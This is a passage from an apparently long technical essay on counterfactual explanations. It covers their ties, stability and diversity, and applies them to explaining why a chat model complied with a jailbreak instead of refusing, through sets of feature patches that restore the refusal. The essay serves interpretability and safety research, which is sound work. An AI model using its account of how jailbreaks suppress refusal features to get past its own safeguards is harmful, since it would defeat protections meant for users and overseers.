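Minimizing L1 doesn't always produce a tie. If the changes in the five-change example could be partial, all of A plus 80% of B would have a smaller total than any other combination. There is a tie here because the first two features have equal effects per unit, much as the salary and the bank balance did in the lender example after rescaling.

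The measure can also change which of two explanations counts as smaller. In the firearms case, the layer-11 list is smaller than the layer-3 list by number of patches (two versus five) and by the summed sizes of the reported changes (2.98 versus 3.95). But the layer-3 list is smaller by Euclidean distance (about 1.86 versus 2.11). That reversal may mean little, because activations can be much larger in one layer than in another, and a fair comparison would need a rescaling like Wachter's.

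### The upper limit

One subset-minimal set can never contain another, because the larger one would then have changes to spare. This limits how many there can be. With $n$ possible changes, the most is

$$\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2\rfloor},$$

the number of ways to choose half of them. Wang and colleagues give this as the worst case for their method. The limit is 10 for five changes, 924 for 12, and 184,756 for 20.

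A model reaches the limit when any half of the changes is enough and no smaller number is. If all five changes in the example were worth 4 points, every set of three would total 12 and every pair only 8. All ten sets of three would then be explanations, and all would be minimum-size. At the other extreme, if A were worth 10 and the other four were worth 2 each, A would be the only explanation. Ties are therefore more common when many changes contribute about equally than when one dominates.

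The limit is a poor guide to how many explanations to expect. Wang and colleagues listed every subset-minimal explanation for patients whom a small network had classified as having an underactive thyroid, using four laboratory measurements. Up to six explanations per patient were possible, but their method found only one.

### Sets that flip an answer and sets that keep it

The seven sets explain why the model didn't refuse. To explain why it complied, one can look for features that guarantee compliance as long as they keep their jailbreak values. If A, B and C keep theirs, only D and E can change. They are worth 7 points, so the model complies whether or not they change.

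The five changes total 22 points, so a set guarantees compliance if blocking it removes at least 13. The smallest such sets are ABC, ABD, ABE, ACD, ACE, ADE and BCD. It is a coincidence that there are again seven.

The two lists determine each other. Guaranteeing compliance requires blocking at least one change in every set that would restore the refusal. ACE does this because it shares a member with AB, AC, AD, BCD, BCE, BDE and CDE. BCE does not, because it leaves A and D free, and they total 10. Likewise, AB restores the refusal because it shares a member with every set that guarantees compliance. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that this holds for classifiers in general. A hitting set is a set that shares a member with every set on a list, and each minimal explanation of one kind is a minimal hitting set of all the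 explanations of the other kind.

We can use this duality to prove that an explanation is minimum-size without trying every alternative. No single change belongs to all of ABE, ACE and BCD, so no single change can restore the refusal, and the minimum is two changes. Hadad and colleagues used the same idea to find lower limits on the size of circuits in small image classifiers. Their method relies on monotonicity and on formal verification tools, which can't yet handle the largest models.

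The sets that flip a decision may be much easier to list than the sets that keep it. For decision trees, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) gives an efficient way to list all the sets of the first kind, and notes that no such shortcut exists for the second. Sets that keep a decision often tie, even in simple systems. In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) wrote nine rules that decide whether an AI agent may use a tool, based on ten facts about the request. They checked all 124,416 possible requests, and 52% had more than one minimal set of facts that guaranteed the decision.

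### When no single change was necessary

Suppose someone makes all five changes and the model refuses with a score of 22. Lawyers often use the "but for" test, under which something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. No single change passes this test, even though the five together caused the refusal, because the model still refuses when any one of them is undone. Undoing A lowers the score to 16, and undoing any other change leaves it higher.

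Philosophers call this overdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) distinguishes it from preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and a backup does not. If one assassin fires and a second sees the shot and holds back, the first clearly killed the victim, even though the victim would have died anyway. It is less clear what to say when both causes operate. David Lewis, whose 1973 theory shaped the modern debate, thought people had no clear judgements about such cases, which made them poor tests of a theory.

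Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of causation that covers both situations and has three conditions. The cause and the effect must both have happened. Changing the cause must prevent the effect, possibly with some other facts held fixed. The cause must also be minimal, so that no part of it meets the other two conditions alone. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a fire to show why minimality is needed. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused the fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. Minimality would exclude a redundant patch from a LOCA list for the same reason it excludes the sneeze.

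The versions of the definition differ over which other facts we may hold fixed. Halpern's example is a forest fire started by lightning and an arsonist's match, either of which would have been enough. The original version lets us suppose that the arsonist never dropped the match. The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the match. The 2015 version lets us hold other facts fixed only at their actual values. The match did drop, so the forest still burns without the lightning. Under this version, the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each alone is only part of it.

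The same analysis applies to the jailbreak, with the model's compliance as the effect and the features' jailbreak values as possible causes. If the five features don't influence one another, the causes under the 2015 version are the seven subset-minimal sets. Each feature is then part of a cause but not a cause by itself, whereas under the original version each is a cause by itself. Neither version ranks shorter sets above longer ones, because the minimality condition only rules out unnecessary parts, so under the 2015 version CDE is as much a cause as AB.

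Halpern thinks people can prove that a definition is useful, but not that it is correct. Whether an event counts as a cause also depends on which variables the model of the situation includes. If we add variables that record whether lightning, the match or both started the fire, the lightning becomes a cause by itself even under the 2015 version.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies these ideas to neural networks. If two neurons each drive a third close to its maximum, ablating either one has little effect, and a search that tests one component at a time will miss both. Mueller recommends searching over sets of components, with greedy search as a compromise that needs less compute, and activating components as well as ablating them. Preemption occurs in language models, where backup components compensate for ablated ones. But Mueller knew of no demonstrated case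 of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components' effects usually add up, so each one can be measured.

The five changes also behave this way. Undoing A lowers the score from 22 to 16, but the model still refuses. The overdetermination appears only because a threshold turns a continuous score into a choice between refusing and complying. A researcher who records only that choice will see several interchangeable explanations and miss how much each change contributes to the score.

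## When a small change to the input or the model overturns the explanation

The seven tied explanations in the five-change example all concerned one prompt and one model, but attackers reword their prompts and developers update their models. An explanation is stable if small changes to the input or the model change it only slightly. Most of the research on stability is about loan decisions, where it is usually called robustness.

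Jiang and colleagues treat the two kinds of change separately. Stability under changes of input requires that if one model rejects two applicants with nearly identical finances, it should be possible to give them nearly identical explanations. An explanation is stable under changes of model if following it still works after the model is retrained. An applicant who was told to earn £55,000, and now does, should get the loan even if the bank has retrained its model in the meantime. A lender can achieve one kind of stability without the other. If it tells every rejected applicant to reach £55,000, its advice is consistent, but all of it fails if the new model requires £56,000.

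### A proof on a line

Some instability comes from the search. A method that starts from random points or follows local gradients may give different answers for almost the same input, and a better search would fix this. But Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that for some models even a perfect search can't give stable answers.

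They require two things of a method. It must point to a change that works whenever the person is able to make one, and its answer must vary continuously with the input, without jumps. Let $\delta$ be the furthest a person can move, and let $T(x)$ be the set of points within $\delta$ of $x$ that would get them accepted. Whenever $T(x)$ isn't empty, the method's answer $\varphi(x)$ must satisfy

$$\varphi(x)=\alpha\,(y-x)\quad\text{for some }\alpha>0\text{ and some }y\in T(x).$$

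This requirement is lenient because the answer only has to point in a direction that works. By the theorem, for any $\delta$ there is a continuous model for which no method that gives a single answer can meet both requirements.

We can prove this for $\delta=1$ with a model that has one input. Suppose the model accepts $x$ if $x^2\ge 1$, and nobody can move by more than 1. Someone at 0.1 can reach 1 by moving 0.9 to the right, but can't reach −1, which is 1.1 away. Only a move to the right works anywhere between 0 and 1, so $\varphi$ must be positive there. Between −1 and 0, only a move to the left works, so $\varphi$ must be negative. At 0, moving by 1 in either direction works, but a continuous function that is negative just to the left of 0 and positive just to the right must equal zero at 0. A person at 0 would therefore not move and would stay rejected.

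Letting people move slightly further doesn't remove the contradiction. If they can move by up to 1.2, anyone between −0.2 and 0.2 can go either way. The method must still recommend "left" below −0.2 and "right" above 0.2, so somewhere in between it recommends no change to a person who could have been accepted. If people can move by up to 2, the contradiction disappears for this model, because everyone can get to −1 and the method can always recommend "left". Someone at 0.9 would then have to move 1.9 when 0.1 would have been enough. A method that must report the nearest accepted point still jumps at 0, however far people can move.

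Fokkema and colleagues also give a more practical example, in which a website accepts a profile photo only if the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background is large enough. If the two are equally bright, making the background sufficiently lighter or darker would get the photo accepted. The researchers ran several popular explanation methods on such a photo. Some gave every pixel a score of zero, and others gave every pixel the same score, which amounts to brightening or darkening the whole picture, so following them would not have changed the contrast.

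### Rare ties affect everyone near them

On the line, only the person at exactly 0 faces a tie. For classifiers in general, if people can change their inputs freely, a point picked at random has zero probability of having more than one nearest accepted point. One could therefore accept a jump at the few points where ties occur.

The jump affects everyone near a tie. The nearest accepted point is 1 for a person at 0.01 and −1 for a person at −0.01. These people are 0.02 apart, but their explanations are 2 apart, 100 times as far. Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, use the same argument in any number of dimensions to show that this ratio has no upper limit, since halving the distance between the two people doubles the ratio. Fokkema and colleagues note that in extreme cases every possible input could be close to a tie. They expect problems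 with most models more complex than a linear one, including decision trees and neural networks.

If a method can't be both useful and stable, Fokkema and colleagues would choose usefulness, since recourse is meant to help someone get a different decision. That makes sense for a loan applicant, but someone who wants to understand the model has more reason to care about stability. The model gives the people at 0.01 and −0.01 exactly the same score, yet their opposite explanations suggest a difference between them.

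### Ways around the theorem

One option is to use only models whose accepted region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted points stays inside the region. Fokkema and colleagues prove that the nearest accepted point is then always unique and moves continuously with the input. If the model on the line accepted only $x\ge 1$, everyone below 1 would be told to move right by $1-x$. Linear models qualify, but few others do, and adding a single squared input can make the region non-convex.

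Another option is to describe the change more abstractly. "Increase the contrast" is correct and stable advice for every rejected photo, but the user still has to decide whether to make the background lighter or darker, so the tie remains.

A method could also return a set of answers, and Leofante and Potyka study one that reports every counterfactual whose distance is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the nearest one's. They prove that one person's nearest counterfactual will also appear in the list of anyone less than $\epsilon/2$ away. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the people at 0.01 and −0.01 would both see options on both sides. But the guarantee covers only the nearest option, so moving from 0.049 to 0.051 would still remove every option on the left. The list can also be infinitely long, as it is here, since it includes every accepted point up to 0.1 further away than the nearest. Leofante and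 Potyka therefore cut it down to a few dissimilar options and test the stability of the result experimentally.

### Equally accurate models can give different explanations

Even if the input stays the same, the model may not. Developers can often train several models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individual people. This is called predictive multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect. As Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) recount in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Leo Breiman brought the second name into statistical modelling in 2001, borrowing it from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film about conflicting accounts of one event. If $\hat\theta$ are the parameters with the lowest loss $L$, the Rashomon set contains all the models that come close:

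$$R(\epsilon)=\{\theta: L(\theta)\le L(\hat\theta)+\epsilon\}.$$

Explanations can disagree between models as well as within one, because each model in the set can have its own. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (Kinjo, 2025) gives the example of an applicant who needs £5,000 more income under one model and £15,000 more under an equally accurate one. The applicant has no control over which model the bank uses.

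An explanation of one model may not apply to another, even when both make the same decision. In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel trained 200 small networks that differed only in their random seeds and kept the best 3%, whose accuracy ranged from 93.3% to 93.6%. In some cases, the nearest boundary between the two decisions shifted considerably from one network to the next. For some inputs, the networks agreed on the prediction, but the gradients of their outputs pointed in very different directions.

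### Staying close to real data

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, asked which kind of counterfactual is most likely to still work when the model changes. They compared the smallest changes that flip the decision, which they call sparse counterfactuals, with counterfactuals that must also resemble real data. They prove that, with a perfect model of the data, the extra requirement makes the change less than twice as large, and they expect the difference to be larger in practice.

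One study generated counterfactual explanations for a single model on two credit datasets, then tested them on other models with similar error rates. Counterfactuals close to real data remained valid more often in almost every comparison, but they required larger changes to the input. Jiang and colleagues note that many of them still failed.

One rejected applicant shows where the difference comes from. This person had been 30 to 59 days late with a payment three times, 60 to 89 days late zero times, and more than 90 days late four times. A sparse method recommended one fewer payment 30 to 59 days late and two more payments 60 to 89 days late. The model would have accepted this, but it is absurd advice, and there is little reason to expect another model to accept it. The method that stayed close to real data recommended having no payments 30 or more days late. That is a much bigger change,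 but most credit models would approve someone with that record.

### Adding a safety margin

Newer methods search directly for a change that a whole set of models would accept. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, in *ElliCE*, a paper from 2025, approximate the Rashomon set with an ellipsoid around the trained model. For a linear model that accepts scores of at least $t$, a counterfactual $x_c$ works for every model in the ellipsoid if

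$$\hat\theta^{\top}x_c-\sqrt{2\epsilon\,x_c^{\top}H^{-1}x_c}\;\ge\;t.$$

The first term is the trained model's score, and the second is a safety margin. The matrix $H$ measures how quickly the loss rises as the parameters move away from $\hat\theta$, so the margin is larger in directions where the data leave the parameters less certain.

Suppose a model multiplies a single input by 1 and accepts scores of at least 1, and equally good models multiply it by anything from 0.9 to 1.1. The input must then reach about 1.11 to pass under every model. This adds 11% to the distance for someone who starts at 0, but more than doubles it, from 0.1 to 0.21, for someone who starts at 0.9. In this example, robustness increases the distance by the largest proportion for people who only just missed the threshold.

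For linear models, Turbal and colleagues prove that ElliCE's counterfactual is unique and that, when the input changes, it moves no further than the input does. This fits with Fokkema and colleagues' result that the points that every linear model in a set accepts form a convex region. Uniqueness also depends on using Euclidean distance, which made the answer unique in the three-feature example too. For neural networks, ElliCE varies only the last layer. Its counterfactuals still work for every model in the ellipsoid, but the proofs of uniqueness and stability don't cover changes to the network's original inputs.

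The table shows their results for small neural networks on a diabetes dataset, alongside those of three earlier robust methods. An explanation counts as surviving only if every alternative model accepts it. Its length is its Euclidean distance from the original input.

| Method | Survived retraining | Length | Survived altered weights | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElliCE | 98% | 2.15 | 98% | 3.22 |
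| T:Rex | 94% | 2.47 | 94% | 4.18 |
| ROAR | 86% | 1.86 | 31% | 1.86 |
| PROPLACE | 48% | 2.01 | 8% | 2.01 |

The alternative models came from retraining with new random seeds in the first test and from small changes to the trained model's weights in the second. ElliCE did equally well on both, but its explanations were 50% longer on the second. ROAR looked fairly robust on one test and poor on the other, with explanations of the same length. So calling an explanation robust means little without specifying which alternative models that covers.

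### What a shared explanation costs

Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, drops the requirement that the models have similar parameters or even the same architecture. For a list of models $h_1,\dots,h_n$ and a budget $\delta$ on the size of the change, the method, ORPM, tries to solve

$$\min_{x}\;\max_{i}\;\ell(h_i(x),1)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x_0,x)\le\delta.$$

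Here, $\ell$ is small when a model accepts with high confidence, and $c$ measures the change from the original input $x_0$. ORPM repeatedly looks for a good change, then gives more weight to the models for which $\ell$ is largest under that change.

Jabbari measured how much harder it is to satisfy several models than one. With 24 linear models of German credit data and a budget of 2, an average of 92.5% of applicants could satisfy any given model. Only 64.4% could satisfy every model using a different change for each, and 57.2% could do it with a single change. So about 7% of applicants had an explanation within the budget for every model but none that worked for all of them. ORPM found a shared change for 57.1%, almost the maximum. Raising the budget to 5 increased this to 99.7%, so most of the conflict disappeared when applicants could make larger changes.

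The results were worse for models that the search hadn't seen. Jabbari also computed the smallest change that would satisfy all of 12 neural networks, then tested it on 50 new networks. On data about criminal defendants, this change satisfied all 12 original networks for 92% of people, but it satisfied all 50 new ones for nobody. The success rate on the new networks was at most 2% on every dataset in this comparison. The smallest change is fragile because it does just enough to satisfy the networks it was built for. ORPM did much better on the defendants' data, with 92% on the original networks and 90% on the new ones, because it uses its budget to raise the lowest score instead of stopping at the boundary. But on the German credit data, its success rate fell from 94% on the original networks to 20% on the new ones.

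Larger changes have drawbacks beyond the extra effort. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, tested three robust methods on 39 datasets and found that robustness pushes people towards regions where accepted examples are common, which tend to reflect how the majority behaves. This leaves people with fewer options and widens gaps between groups. They object that robust recourse makes applicants bear the burden of a change that the lender decides on. A lender with several equally good replacement models could instead choose one that still accepts people who followed its earlier advice.

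### What carries over to jailbreaks

Paraphrasing an attack can change which explanation a search returns, even if the old explanation still works. In the five-change example, a greedy search picked A (6 points) and B (5), while C was worth 4. Suppose a paraphrase lowers B to 4.4 and raises C to 4.6. The search now returns A and C, but A and B still total 10.4, enough to restore the refusal. A check of an explanation's stability should therefore include two tests. One is to repeat the search on the paraphrase and compare the lists, which matters more for a claim about what caused the failure. The other is to apply the old changes to the paraphrase and see whether the model refuses, which matters more for a repair.

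The impossibility theorem shows that, for some models with continuous inputs, the explanation must change abruptly at some point as the input changes. Words aren't continuous, but activations are, so the theorem could apply inside a language model. However, it doesn't show that language models are among the models affected, or how many prompts have two counterfactuals that are almost equally minimal. It therefore doesn't prove that explanations of jailbreaks are unstable.

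The five-change example doesn't force a jump. If the changes can vary in size and their effects add up to a single refusal score, the refusing region is convex, so the smallest change by Euclidean distance is unique and stable. The explanation switches from B to C because the search favors a short list of changes. That the effects add up this way is a reasonable guess for the middle layers of chat models, where there is evidence of a single refusal direction. It is less convincing for early layers, where more computation separates a patch from the output.

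One could check this by applying half of each of two competing changes. In the five-change example, A with half of B and half of C restores the refusal. On the line, half a move left and half a move right cancel out. If such blends usually restore refusals in a real model, the explanations may differ mostly because they are required to be short. If the blends usually fail, the model has the kind of conflict that the theorem depends on.

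The main lesson for updated chat models comes from Brunet and colleagues' finding. Two versions of a model could refuse the same prompts for different reasons, so similar refusal rates don't show that an old explanation still holds. The survival rates from credit and medical data are only an analogy, since those models are far smaller. The methods are also hard to apply to chat models, because ElliCE inverts a matrix with a row for every parameter it varies and Jabbari's approach needs a collection of competing models.

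A developer can check right away whether an old explanation still works on a new version of the model, provided that the feature directions still mean the same thing there. A loan applicant, by contrast, may spend months following advice before learning that it no longer works.

LOCA also resembles the smallest changes that failed on Jabbari's new networks, because it stops as soon as the model refuses. Its patches come in fixed sizes, so the last one may move the model well past the boundary, as the second patch at layer 11 perhaps did in the firearms case, but the method doesn't ensure this margin. A developer who wanted one would have to keep patching after the first refusal, and the list of patches would then no longer be minimal.

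## Giving several explanations instead of one

The lender from the earlier example could explain its refusal by citing either of two equally small changes, a salary of $100,000 or a bank balance of $30,000, and it can tell the applicant both. Wachter and colleagues thought several varied counterfactuals would often help more than the closest one, which may depend on something the applicant can't change. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, adds that if there is no second route to approval, the applicant benefits from knowing that too. Returning a set of explanations is also one way around the impossibility theorem.

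A single explanation can also hide facts about the model. In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) generated several explanations for a defendant whom a model had marked for refusal of bail. The decision would have changed if the charge had been a misdemeanour instead of a felony, or if the defendant had been white. The defendant can't act on either explanation, but the second suggests that the model may be racially biased, which someone who saw only the first would have no reason to suspect.

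### Searching for a varied set

Mothilal and colleagues' method, DiCE, searches for $k$ counterfactuals $c_1,\dots,c_k$ at the same time. For an input $x$ and a desired decision $y$, it minimises

$$\frac1k\sum_{i}\mathrm{yloss}(f(c_i),y)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i}\mathrm{dist}(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det(K),\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{dist}(c_i,c_j)}.$$

The first term, for validity, penalises counterfactuals that don't change the decision. It falls to zero once the model favours $y$ by a set margin, so going further earns no reward. The second term keeps the counterfactuals close to $x$. The third rewards variety, measured by the determinant of a matrix $K$ of similarities between the counterfactuals. Mothilal and colleagues tried a range of weights and settled on $\lambda_1=0.5$ and $\lambda_2=1$.

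For two counterfactuals a distance $d$ apart, the determinant is

$$\det(K)=1-\frac{1}{(1+d)^2}.$$

In the lender example, we can compute $d$ by dividing the difference in each variable by that variable's median absolute deviation, as before, and averaging the two results.

| First counterfactual | Second counterfactual | Distance | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of $100,000 | Salary of $97,500 and balance of $25,500 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
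| Salary of $100,000 | Balance of $30,000 | 1 | 0.75 |

All three counterfactuals just reach the lender's threshold and are equally far from the applicant, so the first two terms are the same for each pair. The determinant is higher for the second pair. It would be zero for two identical counterfactuals, and it levels off as they move apart, reaching 0.89 at a distance of 2. One near-duplicate can sharply lower the determinant of a larger set. The three counterfactuals in the table score 0.13 together, whereas three that were each one unit from the others would score 0.5.

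Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets, requesting up to ten counterfactuals per person. Nearly all the counterfactuals were distinct and changed the decision. Mothilal and colleagues also tried restarting an ordinary search from random points, much as Wachter and colleagues had done. When they requested ten counterfactuals this way on the bail data, most were duplicates or didn't change the decision.

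DiCE's counterfactuals for these models were generally further from the original input than those of the methods without a diversity term. A diverse set may therefore include some counterfactuals because they differ from the others, not because they are small, so its members are not necessarily equally minimal. Some counterfactuals are also poor advice. For a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education, one route to a predicted income above $50,000 was a professional degree, a 57-hour week and marriage. Mothilal and colleagues attribute the marriage advice to a correlation in the data. DiCE remains a common baseline, for instance in *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026).

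### Ruling out earlier answers

Russell's method finds explanations one at a time. After each one, it forbids the changes that explanation used and searches again. If a new prohibition would leave no solution, the method drops it. The search stops when the method gets the same explanation twice in a row.

Suppose the method first finds a higher salary as an explanation for the lender's applicant. It then forbids changes to salary and finds a higher bank balance. Forbidding changes to the balance as well would leave nothing to change, so the method drops the rule against changing the balance, finds the higher balance again and stops with two explanations.

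Russell designed the method for linear models, for which a solver can find the best answer exactly. DiCE works with any model that has usable gradients, including neural networks, but its search may miss good answers. When Mothilal and colleagues compared the two on linear models, DiCE produced more varied sets of explanations, and Russell's method never found more than four for anyone in the bail data.

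### Routes that keep options open

Both methods treat a counterfactual as an end point. *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry* (Sokol, Small and Xuan, 2023) also compares the paths to those end points, because an applicant may need months to follow one path and may have to switch to another. For example, taking a full-time job can rule out going back to university.

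Their measure, opportunity potential, gives the share of the route to one counterfactual that also brings the person closer to another. If $z_a$ and $z_b$ are the straight-line changes that lead to the two counterfactuals, it equals

$$\frac{z_a\cdot z_b}{z_a\cdot z_a},$$

with negative values raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. In the lender example, after rescaling, the salary route is $(1,0)$ and the balance route is $(0,1)$. The measure is 0, so progress on one does nothing for the other. The blend of $12,500 more salary and $2,500 more in the bank is $(0.5,0.5)$. Its opportunity potential is 1 with respect to either of the other routes, so every step towards it also brings both of the others closer. An applicant who isn't sure which will work out could sensibly start with the blend.

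This matters less inside a language model, where an experimenter can apply all the patches in one run and undo them in the next.

### Can people use several explanations?

Mothilal and colleagues call the benefit to people a hypothesis, which they tested with a simple program in place of a person. The program was given the original input and at most ten counterfactuals, and it predicted the model's decision on each new input by copying the decision for the nearest of these examples. It was about as accurate as LIME, a popular method that approximates a model near one input, even though LIME used 5,000 samples. This shows that a small set of counterfactuals carries useful information about the model. Mothilal and colleagues describe the program as a best case, so a person might not extract that information as well.

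Sokol and colleagues expect a long, unfiltered list to overwhelm people. *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024) also says that giving several counterfactuals helps only if people understand the set properly. Russell cites a study by Binns and colleagues in which people preferred counterfactual explanations to explanations based on similar past cases. That supports using counterfactuals, but it doesn't show that giving several is better than giving one.

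Specialists have trouble with multiple explanations too. In interviews by Krishna and colleagues, 84% of practitioners said they regularly saw explanation methods disagree. They had no principled way to choose between them, so they used the method they knew best. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2024) reports this result. The interviews mainly concerned methods that score the importance of each variable.

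### How far ten methods disagree

Brughmans and colleagues ran ten counterfactual methods on 40 datasets. They also ran SHAP, which scores every variable's contribution to a prediction, and Anchors, which looks for conditions that keep the decision the same. They generated 192,000 explanations in total, using 200 inputs per dataset and two models, a random forest and a neural network.

For each input, feature exclusion is the share of variables that at least one explanation leaves out, so it measures how easily somebody could avoid mentioning a given variable. Feature span is the share that at least one explanation includes. The table gives averages over the datasets, with the random forest first and the neural network second.

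| Methods available | Feature exclusion | Feature span |
|---|---|---|
| Four that only seek small changes | 97.0%, 97.8% | 37.4%, 35.6% |
| Six that also seek realistic results | 98.6%, 98.4% | 57.5%, 59.2% |
| All ten counterfactual methods | 99.6%, 99.6% | 62.1%, 63.3% |
| All ten, plus SHAP and Anchors | 99.9%, 99.8% | 73.9%, 72.8% |

Someone with access to all ten methods could therefore avoid almost any single variable and include more than half of the variables. The type of model made little difference.

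The exclusion figures are less dramatic than they look, because a short explanation omits most variables anyway. On the random forests, the method with the shortest explanations changed about 16% of the variables on average, so it alone left out about 84%. The exclusion figures are also calculated for one variable at a time, and avoiding sex, race and age all at once would be harder. But a lender that wants to hide one sensitive variable needs only one explanation that omits it.

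Some of the disagreement also comes from explanations that aren't minimal. Brughmans and colleagues report the results of ten methods for a 26-year-old woman whose predicted income was below $50,000. Nine methods found an explanation, of which four changed her race, two changed her sex and three changed neither. Two of those last three changed only her capital gains, from zero to $8,614. Two of the explanations that changed her race included the same capital gain, along with changes to her age, working hours and country of origin. The capital gain alone was enough, so changing her race was redundant in those two explanations and isn't evidence that the model relied on race. Pruning would remove this kind of disagreement, but not the kind in the five-change example, where all seven explanations are already subset-minimal.

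### Picking the convenient explanation

Whether disagreement between explanations does harm depends on who chooses among them. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) points out that several explanations can help data scientists debug their own company's model. But a bank and a rejected applicant have opposing interests, and Brughmans and colleagues warn that the bank could hide its use of a sensitive variable by picking an explanation that omits it. The applicant would probably accept that explanation, because following it would change the decision. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) had already objected that explanations which highlight a few features give decision makers unchecked power.

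Even if the bank had to state a criterion and report the best explanation under it, it could look at the explanations first and then choose the criterion. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) show this in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* with the example of a 30-year-old woman who has a temporary job and an income of €25,000. In one explanation, she would have received the loan if she had been a man earning €28,000. In another, she would have received it if she had earned €26,000, had a permanent job and been a year older. The first explanation requires fewer changes (two rather than three), but the second has a smaller Euclidean distance after rescaling (1.025 rather than 1.044). Both criteria are standard, and the bank could announce whichever one favours the explanation it prefers.

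Exact ties make the problem worse, because the stated criterion can't separate the explanations. Hinns and colleagues therefore also require a tie-breaking rule, and they take frequent ties as a sign that the criterion is too weak.

They also simulated a provider who ran DiCE with ten random seeds and claimed to report the explanation with the fewest changes. The provider actually avoided any explanation that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the code who checked the first ten cases would have found nothing wrong, but checking the first 100 would have revealed the deception in eight of them.

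The provider can also manipulate the model. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models for which standard searches seemed to offer two groups equally easy recourse. After a small, prearranged change to the data of people in the favoured group, the same searches found much easier recourse for them. This works because the searches follow the local slope to a nearby solution, which may not be the nearest one. The manipulation also worked on DiCE, so asking one search for several explanations does not protect against it.

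Brughmans and colleagues consider showing people every explanation, but that could confuse them and reveal too much about a company's model. Merging the explanations into one could shift the disagreement to how they should be merged. They prefer requiring decision makers to document their choices for a third party to review.

### A varied set can still miss most explanations

Even an honest provider who reports a diverse set of explanations may leave out most of those that exist. DiCE's determinant measures only diversity, or how much the reported explanations differ from one another. Omitted explanations don't affect it, so it doesn't measure coverage, which is how well the reported set represents all the explanations that exist.

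Applying Russell's procedure to the five-change jailbreak shows the difference. Suppose it first finds AB. It then forbids A and B and finds CDE, whose effects total 11. Forbidding any of those three as well would leave at most 8 points, short of the 10 needed for a refusal, so it stops. AB and CDE don't overlap and together include all five changes, so they are about as diverse as two explanations can be, but they are only two of the seven explanations. If the procedure had broken the first tie in favor of AC, it would have returned AC and BDE.

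Omitting explanations can mislead someone who draws conclusions from the set. Blocking A and C disables both AB and CDE, but BDE would still restore the refusal, with 12 points. A reader who knew only AB and CDE might wrongly think that blocking A and C guarantees that the model complies.

Listing every explanation can be impractical when there are many possible changes. When effects add up, publishing the effects and the threshold is a much shorter alternative. Here, the five effects and the threshold determine all seven explanations, so publishing those six numbers would give readers more information than any selection of explanations could. When changes interact, their individual effects are not enough to determine the explanations.

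### What a diverse set for a jailbreak would look like

For the firearms jailbreak, a diverse set would be several lists of patches at the same layer, with few features in common. Each list would restore the refusal on its own. The published lists for layers 3 and 11 don't qualify because they could be two stages of one process. Lee and colleagues' three ways of making a model refuse the hugging request come closer, but that request was harmless and the features had related meanings.

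No published method for explaining jailbreaks appears to produce a diverse set of explanations. One could apply Russell's rule to LOCA by running LOCA, forbidding the patches it used, and running it again. At about seven seconds per explanation, ten runs would take little more than a minute.

It is less clear what to forbid. If the rule covered only the exact combination of token and feature, the next run might return a near-duplicate with a different label, such as the same feature at a neighbouring full stop or another feature that points in almost the same direction. Forbidding every similar direction at every token would avoid this, but the researcher would have to decide how similar is too similar. DiCE's determinant requires the same decision because it needs a distance between lists. A distance based on labels would treat "sexual violence" and "domination" as completely different,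 even if both features have the same effect on later layers.

A failed search would also be hard to interpret, because a second list might exist even if LOCA's greedy search found none. Russell's solver, by contrast, can establish for a linear model that no solution exists under the current prohibitions.

Developers can already choose among several explanations without a diversity method. With seven layers of Llama and three ways of matching tokens, Kumar and Ahuja could have produced up to 21 lists for a single jailbreak. They published the puzzling layer-3 list alongside the neat one from layer 11. A company that wanted its model's failure to look simple could publish only the layer-11 list, and its claim that those two patches restored the refusal would still be true.

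## Whether different explanations describe different mechanisms

If the layer-3 and layer-11 lists for the firearms jailbreak describe the same process, a company that published only the layer-11 list would hide little, but if they describe separate processes, it would hide a second way to make the model refuse. It may also be that one list describes what went wrong, while the other just happens to make the model refuse.

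*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines a mechanism as the organisation of activations, features and operations that together produce a behaviour. A circuit is one way to describe a mechanism. A list of patches describes much less of it, because the list includes a few points where a change would have mattered but not the connections between them. One mechanism can have many such descriptions, so we can't infer the number of mechanisms from the number of explanations.

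### How to tell the cases apart

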